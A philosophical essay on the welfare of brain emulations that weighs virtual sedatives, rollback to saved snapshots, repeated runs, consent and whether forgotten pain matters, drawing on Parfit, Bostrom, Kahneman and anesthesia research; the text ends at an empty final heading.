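Repeating the experiment on one emulation, from the same starting state and with the same settings, adds little evidence that the sedative prevents distress. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the sedative always fails and a 90% chance that it always works, and that each distressed emulation has an independent 5% chance of remembering. Then 50 reports of no remembered distress would cut the chance of failure to about 0.8%. Surgical patients are independent in this way because their bodies and memories differ, but fifty identical runs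 of one emulation are nearly the same run. If the emulation doesn't store the memory in one run, it probably won't in the other 49, so the 50 reports give little more evidence than one.

### Running faster than life

How long distress lasts for an emulation depends on how fast the computer runs it. According to Schons, a modern laptop can comfortably run a model the size of an insect brain, but a basic model on the scale of a human brain ran 120 times slower than real time on about 14,000 graphics processors. At that speed, five minutes of experience would take ten hours to compute, so a researcher who noticed trouble would have plenty of time to stop it.

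Faster hardware would reverse this. Sandberg told Ars Technica that software brains could easily run a million times faster than human ones. At that speed, if the sedative lapsed for one second of laboratory time, the emulation would go without it for more than 11 subjective days, and a five-minute lapse would last about nine and a half years. Emma's testing includes a stage of about 10 million subjective years that takes the company just under two years to run. If a single copy went through all of it, she would be running about five million times faster than a person, and one second would last almost two months for her.

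These conversions assume that experience runs at the same speed as the simulated brain activity, which is the natural assumption for a faithful emulation. Its neurons would go through the same sequence of events at any computer speed, and it would have no internal clue that the outside world had slowed down.

A probe that took one reading per second of laboratory time would check an emulation running at a million times normal speed only once every 11 days of its life, so it could miss a week of distress. The probabilities in the table also don't account for how long the distress lasts. Most people would consider a 4.3% chance of one minute of distress a small risk. If the distress lasted nine and a half years, the same 4.3% chance would mean an average of almost five months of distress per procedure.

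### What software does better than drugs

Sandberg has good reasons to expect virtual painkillers to be "way better than real painkillers". Many failures of anesthesia during surgery happen because drugs wear off or because people of the same weight need different doses. A programmer could set the dose exactly, give it before the first touch, and hold it constant throughout the simulation. Collins expects emulations to let researchers activate or silence anything from part of a single neuron to a whole population, which no drug can do.

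The programmer also has no safety limit on the dose. Doctors have often held back sedation because too much could stop a patient's breathing or harm a baby. An emulated mouse does not need to breathe, and a laboratory could give it many times the dose that would kill a real mouse. This largely answers the worry that the dose will be too low for the stimulus, as long as the laboratory does give a larger dose when needed.

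A programmer can also separate effects that drugs often combine. A virtual sedative need not impair memory or block movement, so a laboratory could leave both intact and have a better chance of noticing if the sedative failed. The paralysis that makes awareness so hard to detect in surgery is used because the surgeon needs relaxed muscles, which a virtual experiment seldom requires.

A programmer can raise inhibition by exactly 40% and still not know how that affects the mouse's experience, if it has any. Copying a known drug would be the safest approach, but the model would have to contain whatever the drug acts on. Scopolamine blocks receptors for acetylcholine, and dexmedetomidine reduces the release of noradrenaline, another chemical that regulates alertness. Zanichelli and colleagues report that brain models still largely omit this kind of signaling. In such a model, a programmer would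 have to imitate the drug by changing something else, so the human evidence about the drug would no longer apply directly.

The strongest possible dose would stop every neuron from firing. Almost anyone who thinks experience depends on brain activity would agree that this prevents distress, but it would also end the experiment. How much brain activity the researchers need therefore limits the dose. Someone studying how the retina and visual cortex detect edges could silence most of the rest of the brain and lose little. But Schons hopes emulations will help researchers find which brain areas to target in treating mental illness, and perhaps which patterns of firing make a life miserable or blissful. A researcher looking for the patterns behind misery cannot silence the circuits that produce them.

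## Is restoring an emulation from a snapshot a kind of amnesia?

A researcher studying the circuits that produce misery cannot silence them, but could save a snapshot of an emulation's complete state before the experiment and load it again afterward, which is called a rollback. Rollback removes memories more thoroughly than any drug, but it does not change the misery the emulation experiences during the experiment.

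### What rollback removes

Suppose that a laboratory wants to study ten minutes of pain in an emulated mouse:

1. The researchers pause the mouse and save its state, S0. This has to include everything that affects what the mouse does next, such as the voltage of each neuron, the strength of each synapse, signals on their way between neurons, and the virtual body and cage. If the model uses random numbers, S0 also includes the place it has reached in the random sequence.
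2. They run the experiment.
3. They write the data they want to a log outside the emulation.
4. They load S0 over the mouse's current state. The mouse is back where it was before the pain began.

A drug that blocks memory does much less:

| | Memory-blocking drug | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| When staff must act | Before the event | Any time after it, if they saved a snapshot beforehand |
| Experience during the event | Sometimes sleepier or less anxious | Unchanged |
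| Conscious memory | Mostly missing, sometimes with fragments | None |
| Learned fear and other implicit memory | May survive | None |
| Body | Wounds, stress hormones and sensitized nerves remain | Back to its earlier condition |
| Clues for the subject | A gap in the day, a sore throat | None |
| Evidence for anyone else | Staff, charts and the patient's body | The log |

The log contains only what the researchers chose to record. If they wanted to know how the touch areas of the cortex respond to a pinch, they might save only the activity of the neurons there. Someone who later suspected that the mouse had been terrified could check only if the laboratory still had S0 and was willing to run the experiment again.

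"Amnesia" may be the wrong word for this. Suppose the researchers leave the original mouse paused, copy S0 to a second computer, run the experiment there, delete the copy and then restart the original. We wouldn't say that the original mouse had forgotten the pain, because it never felt any. The copy felt it and then stopped existing. A rollback does the same thing, with the same calculations, on one computer.

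Philosophers disagree about what makes an individual the same over time, and the answer determines whether the restored mouse has forgotten the pain or a short-lived copy has died. Sandberg leans toward calling it a small death. He told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths that do not seem as bad", as when someone destroys an emulation and restores it without its memories since the last backup. Either way, something went through the ten minutes of pain.

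### The case for rollback

Rollback prevents any lasting harm to the restored emulation. It cannot have flashbacks to the experiment, as some patients who remember waking during surgery do, or react more strongly to later pain because of it, as the boys in Taddio's study did. A living laboratory animal has to recover from a painful experiment, or the researchers kill it.

Rollback also provides an exact control condition. Living mice differ in their genes and histories, so a researcher needs groups of them to tell the effect of a pinch from ordinary variation. A researcher can run an emulated mouse twice from S0, once with the pinch and once without. If both runs use the same random numbers, every difference between them comes from the pinch. One painful run could then replace a group of hurt animals, although a result from one mouse may not hold for others.

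If the researchers see signs of distress in the second minute, they can also halt the program immediately, and the mouse needs no recovery. A surgeon who learns that a patient is awake cannot simply abandon the operation, so the anesthesiologist has to give more drug and hope it works quickly.

### The case against it

Planning to restore the mouse from a snapshot after ten minutes does not reduce any pain it feels before then.

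Rollback also removes the normal checks on careless treatment. A living mouse that is hurt every day starts to avoid the experimenter's hand. It may lose weight and become useless for the experiment, so even an indifferent researcher has some reason to be gentle. A restored mouse that was curious about the hand at S0 will be just as curious on the nine-hundredth run, and using it again takes only computing time.

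Suppose that the ten-minute experiment is distressing, and the laboratory runs it 1,000 times:

1,000 × 10 minutes = 10,000 minutes ≈ 167 hours.

A thousand ten-minute runs add up to almost seven days of distress, and the emulated mouse remembers none of it. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a living brain would complete them in ten minutes of laboratory time. The total is closer to 1,000 mice each suffering for ten minutes than to one mouse suffering for a week, because exhaustion and dread build up over a week of pain, and no run lasts longer than ten minutes.

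A virtual sedative lowers the expected total hours of distress, but if the runs are identical, either all of them are distressing or none are. After a clean result from the imperfect probe, a 4.3% chance of distress remained. If the 1,000 runs were independent, about 43 would be distressing, for a total of about seven hours. If they are identical, the expected total is the same, but there is a 95.7% chance of no distress and a 4.3% chance of distress for all 167 hours.

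In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, the fictional company OpenMind uses rollback routinely. When Emma makes undesirable choices, its staff erase her memory, adjust her and test her again. They also return her to earlier states because she works better in them. For many bureaucratic tasks, she is most productive when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice vacation. If she always believes this, she will never complain about overwork, however many days she has worked.

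### Do identical repeats add up?

A laboratory could have a good reason to repeat a run without changing anything, because recording a whole brain takes far more storage than saving a snapshot. *an ethical puzzle about brain emulation*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, estimates that storing one byte for each of the human brain's 120 trillion synapses would take 120 terabytes. Doing this every millisecond would take 120 petabytes per second. At that rate, a ten-minute recording would take 72 million terabytes, 600,000 times as much as one snapshot. A researcher who later wanted a signal missing from the recording would probably run the experiment again.

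Nick Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences, which he calls Duplication, or one, which he calls Unification. He defends Duplication. Under Unification, making an exact copy of a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so added pain could not be a reason against making the copy. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone would be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed elsewhere.

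His other arguments rely on the universe being infinite, which he thinks quite likely. Every possible human brain state would then almost certainly exist somewhere, whatever anyone did. If Unification were true, nobody could add any new pain or pleasure to the world, even by torturing someone. Unification would also undermine science. Some deluded observers in an infinite universe would measure the wrong temperature for the radiation left over from the Big Bang. We can trust our own measurement because accurate observers are far more common, but Unification would count each possible observation only once, however many observers made it.

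Bostrom's reasoning also covers repeats at different times. Under Unification, he points out, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34, when it entered a sequence that had already occurred. Likewise, the second run of the mouse experiment would involve all the same activity as the first but no new pain, only because the first run had happened.

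*One Self*, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff (1990), takes the opposite view. Zuboff imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious side by side while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any stage, but by the end you have. He concludes that you were in both places all along and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that this puzzle is about which person is which and does not show that there is only one experience, because at every stage there are two working brains, and each can have its own.

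I find Bostrom's reply convincing, but Duplication requires a way to tell when there are two brains. Bostrom imagines slicing a computer's wires lengthwise. The halves remain one computer while they can still affect each other, and become two once insulation separates them throughout, because a fault in one would no longer change what the other does. Suppose a laboratory runs a mouse emulation on three processors to catch errors. If the processors compare results after every tiny step, they probably produce one experience, but if they compare only at the end, they produce three. Repeated runs from S0 are separate because a change to one has no effect on any other.

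### Kent's copies of Alice

In *Replication Ethics* (2019), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent is less sure that the value of identical lives adds up. He imagines a terminally ill 21-year-old, Alice, whose brain doctors scan just before she dies. An isolated computer could then emulate the rest of her life, which would be a good one. It could do this many times, or it could emulate many different people once each. Kent sees no reason to care whether the lives run one after another or all at once. But he finds it hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people.

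Kent describes two versions of this intuition. Under "replication futility", repeating Alice's life adds nothing. Under "replication inferiority", each repeat adds something, but less than a new person's life would. As evidence, he says that he might be glad of an extra year of emulated life, but his gratitude for exact repeats of that year would be "at best muted".

Kent discusses only good lives, and his reasons for replication futility do not all carry over to pain. One possible reason is that identical runs produce a single experience. If so, repeating a mouse's pain adds no harm, just as repeating Alice's run does her no good. Kent's other reasons are about what makes a good universe, such as variety and fairness in who gets to live. A thousand identical pains may be no more interesting than one, but they could still be worse, because how bad pain is does not depend on how interesting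 it is. A participant in the online discussion *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* draws a similar distinction by asking whether people who care less about copies believe there is only one experience, or believe there are two that are not worth twice as much.

In practice, most repeats will differ slightly, because researchers usually change something between runs. Kent argues that small differences should not matter much. If a second identical Alice adds nothing, a second Alice who briefly sees one pixel in a slightly different shade can add very little. A strict believer in Unification has to disagree, because a different shade makes a different experience. The views give very different totals for the 1,000 runs:

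| View | All runs identical | Every run slightly different throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| Strict Unification | 10 minutes | 167 hours |
| Replication futility, applied to pain | 10 minutes | A little over 10 minutes |
| Replication inferiority, applied to pain | Between 10 minutes and 167 hours | Between 10 minutes and 167 hours |

The "little over 10 minutes" should worry anyone who wants to excuse repeated experiments. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life differs much from another's, and raises the same question about cows and sheep. If near-copies barely count, hurting a thousand similar mice might be hardly worse than hurting one, which few people who care about mice would accept.

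A laboratory can decide what to do without settling the question. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that Duplication is true and a 90% chance that repeats add nothing, the expected distress is about 17 hours, roughly a hundred times that of one run.

### Replaying a recording

Could the laboratory avoid the problem by replaying a recording of the first run? The LessWrong post tests this idea with five scenarios, each only slightly different from the one before:

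- **A.** Someone tortures John Smith, then restores his mind and body to their earlier state, as though the torture had never happened.
- **B.** Someone scans his brain and runs a simulation of it being tortured for ten seconds, over and over.
- **C.** Someone stores every step of that simulation on a disk, then loads the steps into memory one after another, each overwriting the last.
- **D.** The same as C, but with the stored steps encrypted and the key lost.
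- **E.** The same as D, but encrypted with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the data.

The post assumes that A is wrong and finds no moral reason to treat a simulated brain differently from a biological one, so B is wrong too. But E only writes random-looking bytes to memory, which cannot matter morally. So either A is harmless or two neighboring scenarios differ morally, and the post finds no such difference.

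The best place to draw the line is between B and C. In B, each state of the brain produces the next, so silencing a neuron halfway through would change everything after that. In C, each state is loaded from disk regardless of the one before, so silencing a neuron would change nothing after that moment. One commenter says the torture in C, D and E did happen, but earlier, when a computer first worked out the steps.

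Another commenter cites *Counterfactuals Can't Count*, a paper against this solution. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. If experience depends on counterfactuals, two programs that go through exactly the same steps could differ in experience because one contains extra code that never runs. This strange result leads the commenter to doubt that computation alone produces experience. The line between B and C may also be blurry, because a program could compute some parts of the brain and look up others in a table.

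Replaying a log is probably harmless, but ordinary rollback experiments are clearly worse, because the computer recomputes the whole brain on every run. A laboratory that expects to need more data should therefore record as much as it can the first time, even if storage costs more than running the experiment again.

### Reversing the computation

Loading a snapshot brings back an earlier state without undoing the steps that followed it. A computer could instead undo those steps one by one. If a program adds 3 to a number, it can recover the original by subtracting 3, which computer scientists call uncomputing, or by restoring a copy saved beforehand, as rollback does.

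The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* (2014) suggests that it might matter morally if someone rewound a simulated torture to "uncompute" it, or perhaps "untorture" the victim. He speculates that a system can be conscious only if it keeps turning microscopic events into lasting records that nobody can undo. If so, a perfectly reversible computer would have had no experience to undo. Aaronson does not claim to know that this is correct, but he likes that it would dispose of many puzzles, including whether a huge lookup table could be conscious.

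Ordinary rollback does not come close to this kind of reversal. A computer that overwrites its memory releases the old values as heat, which spreads tiny traces of them through the room. The researchers also keep a log. At Aaronson's talk, the audience discussed whether destroying all records of an atrocity would mean that it had never happened. Aaronson was willing to accept that it would, but stressed that this would require running history backward, because burning every document and silencing every witness would still leave traces in the air, the soil and the light leaving Earth.

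A quantum computer could in principle completely reverse its own computation. *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (2023) proposes an experiment in which a human-level AI running on a quantum computer would observe something and physicists would then reverse the observation. The paper describes this as very challenging, and no existing quantum computer could run such an AI.

Even perfect reversal might add to the distress. In his 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson asks whether a mind would feel time running backward during the reversal, or whether the forward and backward steps would feel like one experience. He suspects it would feel nothing. But if each reversal were as distressing as the run it undid, 1,000 reversed runs would contain about 333 hours of distress instead of 167.

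Aaronson's idea also implies that whether a mouse is in pain in the fourth minute could depend on whether someone reverses the computation in the tenth. He accepts that we might have to look billions of years into the future to be certain whether something meets his condition. I find this very hard to believe about pain, which doesn't seem to depend on what happens later.

His view gives a laboratory no reason to use rollback. He suspects that a mind is not conscious if outsiders can copy its state exactly and use the copy to predict its behavior. An emulation with a usable snapshot would be such a mind, so if he is right, it could not suffer before or after a rollback. If he is wrong, the rollback does not undo any suffering.

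In his 2013 essay, Aaronson also compares deleting an emulation that has a backup to damaging property. He argues that the law should treat deleting the last copy as murder, because society would lose a unique store of knowledge and experience. He sees it as an advantage that this rule avoids the question of whether emulations are conscious. The rule is useful for deciding when deletion is a crime, but it gives no guidance about pain in a run that the laboratory can restore.

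### Consent

Unlike a mouse, an emulated person could agree to an experiment. Suppose researchers save a snapshot of Emma, explain a painful ten-minute test, and ask for her permission. She agrees, and they run the test and then restore her from the snapshot. Because nothing about her has changed, she will agree again if they ask in the same words, and she will believe she is agreeing for the first time. After 1,000 runs, her 1,000 agreements are no more informative than one.

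The researchers could tell her that this is run 700, and she might then refuse. But she doesn't remember the earlier runs, so she can't check the number and depends entirely on their honesty. If she refuses, they can restore her and try different wording. If each new wording has a 5% chance of persuading her, 45 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one yes (1 − 0.95⁴⁵ ≈ 0.90), and the log might include only the last attempt.

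Rollback also makes Emma's right to withdraw meaningless. Research volunteers can normally stop at any time. If Emma begs the researchers to stop after five minutes, they can stop and restore her to a point where she is willing to start. Her request to stop should count for more than her renewed agreement because she made it knowing what the test was like. A laboratory that takes consent seriously would therefore treat that request as a refusal of all later runs.

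Agreeing to be rolled back is also different from agreeing to an operation under a drug that blocks memory. A patient who agrees to the drug can look forward to waking up with the operation over and no memory of it. The Emma who agrees to the test will live through all ten minutes, and then her run will end. The restored Emma feels fine, but she was never going to feel the pain of that run.

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* gives further reasons to doubt that Emma's agreement would be valid. Consent has to be informed, but OpenMind constantly deceives her. It also shaped the values that might lead her to agree. The paper also argues that consent should meet a higher standard when a procedure does not mainly benefit the person consenting. Doctors need stronger evidence of consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from someone having routine treatment.

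Short-lived copies could be acceptable under better conditions. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a society of emulated people, most of whom are temporary copies that will be deleted after a short task. Each copy knows from the start that its memories will be lost, and the original knew before the copying that it might find itself as the copy. That is much better than Emma's situation, in which nobody tells her how many times she has done this before. But the original never remembers a copy's last minutes, so it could keep agreeing to something that every copy regrets.

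A copy can report its results before it is deleted, so it could also report how it felt. A laboratory could let each run of Emma leave a message that the researchers must read to the restored Emma before asking for her consent again. She would then know what she was agreeing to, if the researchers passed on every message unedited. An emulated mouse could not leave a message, and it would be as trusting on every run as on the first.

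## Does suffering that nobody remembers matter?

An emulated mouse restored from a snapshot and a patient on midazolam can both live through something painful and keep no memory of it. It is easiest to judge whether forgetting makes the pain matter less in a case where the pain has no lasting effects. Suppose Ruth has an hour of surgery under a drug that blocks memory but not pain. She rates the pain 7 out of 10 throughout and asks the surgeon several times to stop. The next day she remembers none of it. Her wound heals normally, and she has no nightmares, new fear of hospitals or extra sensitivity to pain. No doctor could promise a real patient this outcome, since researchers have hardly looked for the aftereffects of forgotten awareness.

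On the simplest view, pain is bad for the person who feels it, at the time they feel it. That would make Ruth's hour as bad as if she remembered every minute. The drug spared her the flashbacks that remembering could have caused, but it didn't make the hour itself any less bad.

### "It didn't happen"

Some doctors talk as though the drug did more than that. In *Iatrogenic Torture* (2008), the philosopher Joel Marks describes preparing for minor surgery on a skin cancer. The injection of local anesthetic would hurt for perhaps five seconds, and his doctor offered a sedative. Marks asked whether the sedative would stop the pain. The doctor said it was not a painkiller and that sedated patients sometimes cry or shout during the injection, but added, "if you don't remember it, it didn't happen."

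Marks replied that people presumably remember nothing after they die, so by this principle no pain in anyone's life would matter. The doctor answered that the dead neither remember nor fail to remember, because only the living can do either. This answer makes the principle stranger. Suppose two patients go through the same painful hour, and one dies on the operating table while the other wakes and forgets. The doctor's principle would then apply only to the survivor, so waking up would make the pain unreal.

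Marks declined the sedative. He had coped with an earlier injection by steeling himself, and he feared that sedation would take away this defense but not the pain. An anesthetist writing in MJA InSight+ (2014) compares the drugs' effect on memory to their own inattention at university, when they never took in the facts. The comparison describes the drugs' effect on storage well, but failing to store a lecture or an operation in memory is no reason to think it didn't happen.

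The doctor may have meant only that forgotten pain happened but no longer matters. The best-known thought experiment on the subject seems at first to support this.

### Parfit's two operations

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines waking in a hospital where he has come for a safe but very painful operation. The patient has to cooperate with the surgeon, so there is no anesthetic. Afterward the staff give each patient a drug that removes all memory of the last few hours. Parfit cannot remember whether he has had the operation yet. His nurse knows that he is one of two patients, but not which one. One had ten hours of surgery yesterday. The other will have one hour of surgery later today.

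Parfit hopes he is the patient who has already suffered for ten hours, and he expects most people to feel the same. They would prefer a life with nine more hours of pain in it, provided that the pain is over. Because the preference depends on the pain being over, it doesn't by itself show that the ten hours count for little because he has forgotten them.

But the patient whose operation is still to come will forget it too. If forgetting made pain unimportant, Parfit would have no reason to dread that hour, yet he does. He also describes a version without amnesia, in which he remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he had five hours of pain and is finished, or he had two hours and will have another hour today. He again prefers the longer ordeal that is over, so his relief comes from the pain being past, whether or not he remembers it. Parfit included the amnesia only to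 make the comparison fair, because a memory of past pain can itself be painful, and nobody has memories of future pain.

A person can also be relieved that pain is over and still think it was bad. Parfit calls the preference for pain to be in the past a bias toward the future, and asks whether it is rational. Someone who cared equally about all parts of their life would hope to be the patient with one hour of agony to come rather than the one whose ten hours are over. Most people would find that attitude hard to accept, but both sides can agree that ten hours of agony are worse than one and disagree only about how to feel toward one's own past.

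The bias also weakens sharply when the pain is someone else's. Parfit imagines living in exile and hearing that his dying mother faces months of suffering that drugs cannot relieve. The next day he learns that the message had the timing wrong, and she has already suffered those months and died. He thinks he would be only a little less distressed. Learning that she spent her last month without pain, no longer troubled by her ordeal, would not help much either.

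Parfit relies on his own reactions and a plausible guess that others share them. If the guess is right, Ruth's surgeon cannot feel the relief that she might feel on learning about her forgotten hour. A laboratory is in the surgeon's position toward an emulated mouse, and it has to decide before the experiment, when all the pain is still to come, whether to relieve it.

Parfit mentions one argument that would excuse more suffering. Some writers think a person can rationally ignore a future period if memory does not link it to the rest of their life in either direction. This takes a "double dose of amnesia", in which the sufferer does not remember their earlier life during the pain and does not remember the pain later. Ruth has only a single dose, because she knows who she is throughout the operation. The same is true of an emulation that starts an experiment from a complete snapshot. Against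 those who think a single dose is enough, Parfit argues that a dying person has reason to care whether their death will hurt, although they will never remember it.

Even a double dose could affect only what Ruth has reason to fear for herself. Someone would still be in pain on the operating table, and the surgeon would have the usual reasons to help that person, no matter who she remembered being.

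### The experiencing self and the remembering self

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that people routinely confuse what they lived through with what they recall. *Living, and thinking about it*, by Kahneman and Riis, describes a life as a string of moments lasting up to about three seconds each, or some 500 million waking moments in 70 years. The experiencing self lives through these moments. The remembering self keeps a small selection of them, judges the past by it and makes the decisions. People say that a scratch near the end of a recording ruined the whole experience of a symphony, but Kahneman and Riis point out that it ruined only the memory, since the listener had already had half an hour of pleasure.

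Memory can lead people to choose more pain over less. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had people hold one hand in painfully cold 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, the same people held the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt but less. When asked which trial to repeat, a significant majority chose the longer one. The longer trial included all the discomfort of the shorter one and added more, so the choice makes sense only as a judgment about the memory.

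The same pattern appeared in hospitals. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) asked patients to rate their pain every minute during a medical procedure and to judge the total pain afterward. Shadmehr (2013) reports that 154 patients had a colonoscopy and 133 had lithotripsy, which breaks up hard masses such as kidney stones. The patients' later judgments followed their pain at the worst moment and in the last three minutes, and they did not judge long procedures to be especially bad. Kahneman called these two findings the peak/end rule and duration neglect.

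Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, then tried to make the memory less unpleasant. They randomly assigned 682 patients to an ordinary colonoscopy or to one in which the doctor left the tip of the instrument resting in the rectum for up to three extra minutes, which is uncomfortable but much less painful than the rest. The staff opened the envelope with the assignment only at the final stage, so it could not affect how they treated the patient before then. Patients, who were not told their group, moved a marker on a screen every minute to show their pain and answered questions about the whole procedure once the drugs had worn off.

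| | Ordinary procedure (345 patients) | Extended procedure (337 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 26.8 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Worst pain, 0 to 10 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain throughout | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Total discomfort as remembered, 0 to 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Had another colonoscopy later (median follow-up 5.3 years) | 48% | 53% |

Patients whose procedure ended more gently remembered it as about a tenth less unpleasant. The effect on whether they came back is less certain. The raw difference in return rates could be due to chance, and it became statistically significant only after adjustment for the patients' history, their reason for having the procedure and what the doctor found.

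This trial doesn't quite show that patients prefer more pain if it ends well, though people often cite it as proof. The extended procedure was less than a minute longer on average. Multiplying average pain by length gives about 99 units for the ordinary procedure and 97 for the extended one, so the patients who remembered the procedure more favorably had no more pain in total. The cold-water experiment is stronger evidence for such a preference, because the longer trial there plainly added discomfort.

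The peak/end rule is also only a rough guide to how these patients remembered their pain. Remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with pain at the worst moment (0.44) or at the end (0.33). It hardly correlated with duration (0.10). Almost nine in ten patients had received midazolam, which might have blurred their sense of time, but duration mattered just as little among those who had no drugs.

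### Which self should count?

Redelmeier and colleagues thought doctors had good reasons to improve patients' memories of a procedure. People who remember a screening test as horrible may skip the next one and die of cancer, and bad memories are themselves unpleasant. The researchers did not claim that patients whose procedure was extended had been better off during it, and they noted that "sometimes things seem better even though they are not."

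Kahneman and Riis side more openly with the experiencing self when it conflicts with the remembering self. They call the preference for repeating the longer cold-water trial "misguided", because adding a period of pain to an episode can only make it worse. Kahneman had once treated people's overall judgments of their lives as merely flawed measurements of their moment-to-moment happiness. By the time of this chapter, he thought researchers should measure both, because memories guide decisions and people care deeply about the story of their lives.

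Ruth's sixty minutes of pain at 7 add up to 420 units, but her remembering self has nothing to score, and that would still be true if the operation had lasted ten hours. Anyone who thinks only the remembering self counts has to say that nine more hours of the same pain would have made no difference to her, which is a strong reason to reject the view.

Many people seem drawn to the view that suffering nobody remembers doesn't matter. Kahneman wrote "I am my remembering self" in a 2011 book and called his experiencing self a stranger (quoted in The Marginalian's *How the Difference Between Your Experiencing Self and Your Remembering Self Shapes*, 2011). Shortform's *Remembering Self*, a summary of the book, describes a choice between two operations. One involves general anesthesia followed by a month of mild pain. In the other, the patient is awake and in intense pain but then receives a drug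 that erases the memory. Many people choose to be awake, which Shortform interprets as indifference to what their experiencing selves go through.

Even someone who cared only about the experiencing self could easily prefer to be awake for the operation, because the anesthetic is followed by a month of mild pain. A month contains about 480 waking hours, so if the operation lasts one hour, intense pain would have to be more than 480 times as bad as mild pain, hour for hour, before the anesthetic became the less painful choice. A fairer test would offer an anesthetic without the month of pain, and few people would probably refuse it.

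People also seem to judge differently when the patient is someone else. According to Shortform, they would prescribe the shorter episode of pain for others, even though for themselves they favor the one that leaves a better memory. This fits Parfit's reaction to his mother's illness. A person may be entitled to disregard their own forgotten pain, much as they may take risks with their own body, but that does not entitle a doctor or researcher to disregard it for them.

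### Plans, preferences and life stories

Parfit contrasts hedonism, on which only the quality of experience counts toward how well a life goes, with theories on which a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. On theories of the second kind, someone who spends 50 years trying to save Venice might have a worse life if the city floods after their death. If events can harm someone without affecting their experience, one might conversely expect a forgotten pain to be harmless if it upsets none of the person's plans.

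On desire theories of well-being, whether forgotten suffering matters depends on which desires count. Some versions add up all of a person's particular desires. For an hour during the operation, Ruth wanted the pain to stop more than she wanted anything else, and it didn't stop. Parfit notes that many desires matter only while they last, and Ruth no longer has this one. But it went unfulfilled for as long as she had it, so on these versions the hour was bad for her.

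Other versions count only a person's global preferences, which concern the shape of their life as a whole. If Ruth sincerely doesn't care about pain she won't remember, her hour doesn't harm her on such a view. Many people's lives would have the same overall shape without a forgotten hour. But if she had always hoped never to be helpless and in agony, the hour would harm her seriously.

Newborn babies have no preferences about their lives as a whole, and presumably neither do mice. If only these global preferences counted, nothing could be bad for them, not even pain they remembered. Anyone who holds this view must accept that or add a separate rule for creatures without global preferences, and the obvious rule is that pain is bad for them when they feel it. It would be odd for the same pain to stop being bad once a creature developed global preferences.

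Emulations make the problem worse, because a laboratory can control whether an emulation has a life story. An emulated person restored every evening to the same saved morning state would have no plans that lasted beyond the day. On a theory that ties harm to such plans, the laboratory would do less wrong by erasing more of the person's memory.

### Glannon and his critics

In a 2014 paper on anesthesia, amnesia and harm, the philosopher Walter Glannon considers a patient who wakes in pain during surgery, receives more anesthetic, and remembers nothing. Glannon thinks the patient was harmed, because everyone has an interest in avoiding pain, but that the harm lasted only as long as he felt the pain. He also separates the sensation of pain from the suffering it causes. Much of suffering is the dread of more pain, which requires some memory of the pain so far, so a drug that blocks memory may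 reduce suffering during the operation as well as after it.

This could help Ruth a little if she could no longer remember the last few minutes. But forgetting can also add to fear, as it did for the woman in NAP5 who forgot that she was having a cesarean. People on midazolam can also still notice that something hurts now, which is most of what was wrong with Ruth's hour.

Neil Levy, one of four commentators who replied to Glannon, doubted that the raw feel of pain is what makes it harmful. Glannon (2014), in *Intraoperative awareness*, explains that Levy's example is pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people feel pain but it does not bother them. Levy suggests that harm may depend on whether information about the pain is available to the rest of the mind for reasoning and action. Glannon answers that people with asymbolia still feel something. Ruth's pain would count as harmful on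 either view. She rated it and begged the surgeon to stop, so the information was available to the rest of her mind, and the drug only kept it from reaching long-term memory. In a later book, Glannon argues that consciousness is good or bad for someone depending on what it is like and what it is about, which would also make her hour bad.

The anesthetist Andrew Davidson pointed out that Glannon's perfect memory-blocking drug already has real counterparts in babies and people with dementia, who do not form lasting memories (Salis and Brenna, 2022, *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*). Anyone who thinks forgotten pain is unimportant should be willing to set the broken arm of a patient with dementia without pain relief, which few people would accept. Davidson also gave the example of doctors who sedate patients for painful procedures, knowing that they will feel some of the pain and forget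 it. Most people accept this common practice, which is awkward for those who think forgotten pain always matters.

Salis and Brenna try to explain why. They divide pain into the immediate sensation, which painkillers treat, and its lasting effects on thought and behavior, which memory-blocking drugs prevent. They define harm as a lasting fall in well-being below what a rational person would find acceptable. On this definition a needle prick is not a harm, but Ruth's hour would not be one either, because it had no lasting effects. Yet they also hold that doctors are obliged to relieve severe pain they can foresee. Once the pain can no longer damage the body, they write, relieving it further is "a purely ethical imperative." So even they think there is a reason to help Ruth that does not depend on lasting effects.

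Adam Kolber's reply, *The limited right to alter memory* (2014), is about whether patients should be free to erase their memories. A memory of mistreatment can be evidence of it, and someone who cannot remember being hurt cannot complain. Shepherd, in *Minimizing harm via psychological intervention*, recommends telling patients before surgery that they might wake and what it could be like. He notes that women who know what to expect in childbirth are less likely to develop post-traumatic stress, but admits that this may not carry over to paralyzed patients, who have less control and less support. Patients would usually remember a warning given before midazolam, so it could help even those who will forget the operation. This would not work for mice, which cannot understand a warning.

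### Where the views agree

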